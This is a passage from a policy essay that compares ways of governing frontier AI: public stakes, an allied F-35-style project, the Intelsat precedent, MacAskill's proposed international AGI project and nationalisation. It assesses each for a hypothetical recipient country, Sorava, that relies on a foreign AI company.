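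A home government could buy shares too. Senator Bernie Sanders filed a bill in June 2026 that would put 50% of the voting shares of American AI companies into a public fund, according to Tom's Hardware. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. David Sacks opposed government stakes and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

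Half the votes in Castell would give Norland much more influence over the company's conduct than a 5% stake would. But if Norland's voters received a yearly dividend from Castell, any discount for Sorava would reduce that dividend. Public ownership could therefore make cheap access for foreigners less popular.

### Belfield's allied project

Belfield proposes moving frontier training into a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin is the main contractor and allied governments share the cost. Partners that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. The AI project would grow in five stages:

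1. Governments agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips.
2. Companies build a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and use it to train and test a frontier model. Members get access.
3. If this works, the partners repeat it with each new generation of chips.
4. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the project first, or for a time only to the project. Other companies must then join if they want to train at the frontier.
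5. Rivals such as China stay outside, but the project becomes the main site for arms control inspections.

The US government would make the decisions. It would consult allies and companies, which could withdraw if they disagreed.

Belfield claims that including allies and companies would have three advantages. They would share the cost and bring things the United States lacks, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. With so many partners watching, a single leader would also find it hard to plan a secret training run or a surprise attack, which might reassure rivals.

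Belfield uses judgement rather than measurement to rank the allied project against a purely private one and a purely national one on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

His own list of drawbacks is long:

- **Sharing:** Washington may not want to give allies any say or any of the benefits.
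- **Spies:** More members mean more chances for espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union secrets from the American bomb project, had British citizenship.
- **Staff:** Security vetting and windowless offices would drive researchers away and slow the work.
- **Power:** Perhaps four frontier projects would become one, with fewer approaches and more bureaucracy.
- **Cost:** The F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.
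- **Rivals:** Countries outside the project might feel threatened by it.

The cost-sharing argument has weakened since 2024 because private investors have put in far more money than Belfield expected most companies to raise. It would become stronger again if investors became unwilling to keep funding the companies.

The project would help most with restraint, because governments would guard the weights and a company that wanted to train alone would struggle to get chips. Belfield doesn't settle the terms that would determine price and delivery, and he leaves the bargaining power of poorer countries to later research.

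Even a partner that pays can be denied delivery. Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002, made parts for the aircraft and planned to buy about 100 of the jets. The United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, which American officials feared would expose the aircraft's secrets. The US Air Force later bought eight of the jets Lockheed Martin had built for Turkey. Sorava would contribute neither money nor parts, so it could expect less protection against being denied delivery than Turkey had.

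### Intelsat and its private American member

Governments have jointly owned a commercial technology before. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how the United States and its allies built the first global communications satellite system.

In 1960 the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned its own satellite network. The design needed expensive ground stations, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. President Kennedy wanted those countries included, partly to win them over from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Congress therefore created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company with a legal mandate to build a global system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers and the public each got half its shares, and the president appointed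 three of its 15 directors.

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat) followed in 1964, with two linked agreements. Governments signed one, and the telecommunications body each government chose signed the other. These bodies paid for the satellites and owned the system. Most were state agencies or approved monopolies, but the United States chose Comsat. According to GAO's *Telecommunications*, three federal agencies oversaw American membership and instructed Comsat on how to represent the country.

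A member's investment and votes depended on how much it used the system. If the satellites cost $500 million and a country accounted for 2% of the use, its telecommunications body would invest $10 million and receive 2% of the votes and returns. Every member also paid for the service it used.

The United States accepted that the first terms would be temporary. This let the Americans start quickly, while their technical lead was greatest, and let the Europeans renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger.

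| | Interim terms, 1964 | Permanent terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a handover that lasted until 1979 |
| American votes | About 60% at first, and never less than half | No more than 40% |
| Who decided | One committee, with votes by share | An assembly with one vote per government, and a board that ran the system |
| Separate satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a set procedure |

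Under the interim terms, the United States could block any decision, but it needed another 12.5% of the vote to pass important ones. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block those decisions indefinitely.

Intelsat charged all users the same price for the same service, so busy routes across the Atlantic helped pay for quiet ones elsewhere. This rule applied only to wholesale prices. In about 1991, Comsat was charging American customers $610 a month for a voice circuit that Intelsat priced at $390, though some of the difference covered Comsat's own costs. So an AI treaty should also limit what national resellers may charge customers such as hospitals.

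The system reached every inhabited continent by 1969, five years after the first agreements. It is the best precedent for using ownership to improve delivery, because a company with a public mandate served countries that AT&T would probably have neglected.

American control also encouraged competitors. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite, only if it did not compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

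From the 1970s, national and regional satellites took some of Intelsat's customers, and fibre-optic cables later took many more. Competitors could cut prices on the most profitable routes, which Intelsat could match only by cutting prices everywhere. Many of its owners told the GAO that universal service at equal prices made it hard to compete. The GAO reported that Comsat's share had fallen to 19% by 1996. The end of the Cold War had also removed Washington's main political reason for supporting the system.

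Congress called for full privatisation in 2000, and Intelsat became a private company in July 2001. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving countries that relied on it. Some of the poorest customers got contracts that protected their capacity and prices until 2013. Sorava should ask for similar protection in advance, in case a joint AI project is ever sold.

### MacAskill's plan for AI

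MacAskill and Hadshar cite Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build something with commercial and strategic value. A small group of allies agreed on terms within two years, and weighted votes kept the United States in charge while giving the others real influence. A joint AI project could likewise give the United States more money, talent and legitimacy, and give its allies technology they could not build alone.

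MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AI matters more to armies than communications satellites did, and that governments have less experience building it. The United States also needs its allies more than it did for satellites, because they make the chips. That improves the allies' terms but could slow the talks. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that a joint project is necessarily a good idea.

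An AI project would also have to win over or displace companies with billions of dollars in revenue. Congress didn't face this problem when it created Comsat, because no one yet had a commercial satellite network to lose.

MacAskill proposes exact ownership shares in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The United States would own 52% of the project, and eight founding allies would share 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, though companies would get no votes. The last 10% would belong to countries in good standing, including those outside the project that verifiably trained no model above 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission. Those countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models.

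This proposal comes closer to the NPT's exchange than the others in this group, because a country that holds back gets a stated share of the profits. Countries would split half of the 10% equally and the other half by population. If 150 countries with a total of 6 billion people qualified, Sorava, with 10 million people, would get about 0.04% of the profits. If the project earned $200 billion a year and paid it all out, Sorava would receive about $83 million, twice what it now pays Castell.

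Sorava would have no seat on the board, however, because a country needs more than 1% for that. Removing a country from good standing would take a two-thirds vote and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, which is some protection against a sudden cutoff. But price is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so the United States could raise it alone. The United States would also have half of the project's computing power on its territory. MacAskill would give the founding members switches to shut down the data centres if the United States seized control, but the switches could not keep Sorava's service running.

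MacAskill tentatively favours such a project, but has become more hesitant since first writing the plan.

### Nationalisation

A state that owned its frontier companies would come closest to the position of the nuclear powers in 1968. Some writers already want nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) supports a takeover if private investors turn away.

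An American president probably could not take control of the frontier companies without Congress. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. President Wilson had such authority when he took control of the railways in 1917. The government ran them until 1920 and paid the owners for their use rather than buying the companies.

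The Defense Production Act might offer a less direct route. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points out that the act lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services. Without taking over any company, a president could use this power to reserve scarce computing capacity for a government project, which would stop private companies from training frontier models. Experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

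If the government took the companies themselves, the Constitution would require it to pay just compensation, which normally means market value. If Castell were worth $500 billion and Norland borrowed the full price at 4%, the interest would cost $20 billion a year. Norland would receive Castell's profits in return, but if it only wanted to secure cheap access for recipient states, it could reserve 5% of Castell's capacity for about $750 million a year.

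A government that waited for share prices to collapse would pay less but take on a company that investors no longer wanted to finance. Fortune (2026) makes this objection even to partial stakes, calling them a bailout for companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year.

The main safety argument for nationalisation is that a single owner could slow down without losing customers to a domestic competitor, and could guard model weights like military secrets. Belfield ranks a national project first for security but last for avoiding a race, because foreign governments would see it as a threat and hurry to catch up.

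If Norland owned Castell, it would also be judging the safety of its own company. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished the agency and separated the two jobs. Norland would need a regulator that could overrule the ministry running Castell.

The danger of concentrated power is more serious. A government that controlled the only frontier models could use them against its opponents, and there would be no private company to refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted its models for domestic surveillance. Congress and the courts could still object, but only if they knew how the models were being used, and secrecy could keep them from finding out. The American bomb project was so secret that Truman learned its details only after he became president.

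Nationalisation could also slow innovation. One project would try fewer ideas than several competitors, and a state that bought a company's computers could not force its researchers to stay. Adam Thierer makes a broader case against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noting that every major technological revolution eventually brings similar demands. This pattern is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the demands were always wrong.

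Allies also have reason for distrust. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American bomb project, but the United States shut them out after the war.

### Whether a state is a better supplier

Nationalisation would do most to make Norland's promises about conduct credible, though it wouldn't prevent theft from the company. If Castell became part of a ministry, even a clause limited to Norland's own conduct would cover Castell's releases. If Norland merely bought all the shares, the treaty would still have to state that Norland is responsible for the company.

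Norland could also set the price itself, but its parliament would have to accept the lost revenue every year. Delivery would no longer depend on a private owner's decision, though state plants can run short too, as the American enrichment plants did in 1974.

The European gas trade suggests that a state supplier is reliable when it wants good relations with the buyer. The Russian state owns just over half of Gazprom, which cut off gas to Ukraine in January 2009 during a dispute over prices and debts. Parts of south-eastern Europe lost their gas for about two weeks. In 2022 Gazprom stopped most of its deliveries to the EU after Russia invaded Ukraine. Norway's government owns 67% of Equinor, which increased its gas deliveries to Europe that year. Equinor charged market prices and made record profits, so good relations with Norway did not get European buyers a discount.

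A private Castell might drop Sorava for a customer that pays more. If a state owned Castell, it might have the company serve Sorava at a loss for decades to keep Sorava's friendship, then order it to cut Sorava off during a quarrel unrelated to AI. Probably nobody inside the company would resist that order, whereas 3M resisted when Washington asked it to stop exporting masks in 2020.

Sorava would also find it harder to collect damages, because courts often refuse to seize a foreign state's property. The Austrian energy company OMV avoided this problem in November 2024 by withholding payments for gas to recover the €230 million that arbitrators had awarded it against Gazprom's export business. Gazprom stopped its deliveries within days. Sorava pays Castell only $40 million a year, so withholding payment would recover little. Sorava should ask a state-owned Castell for the same deposit in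 a foreign bank that it would want from a private one.
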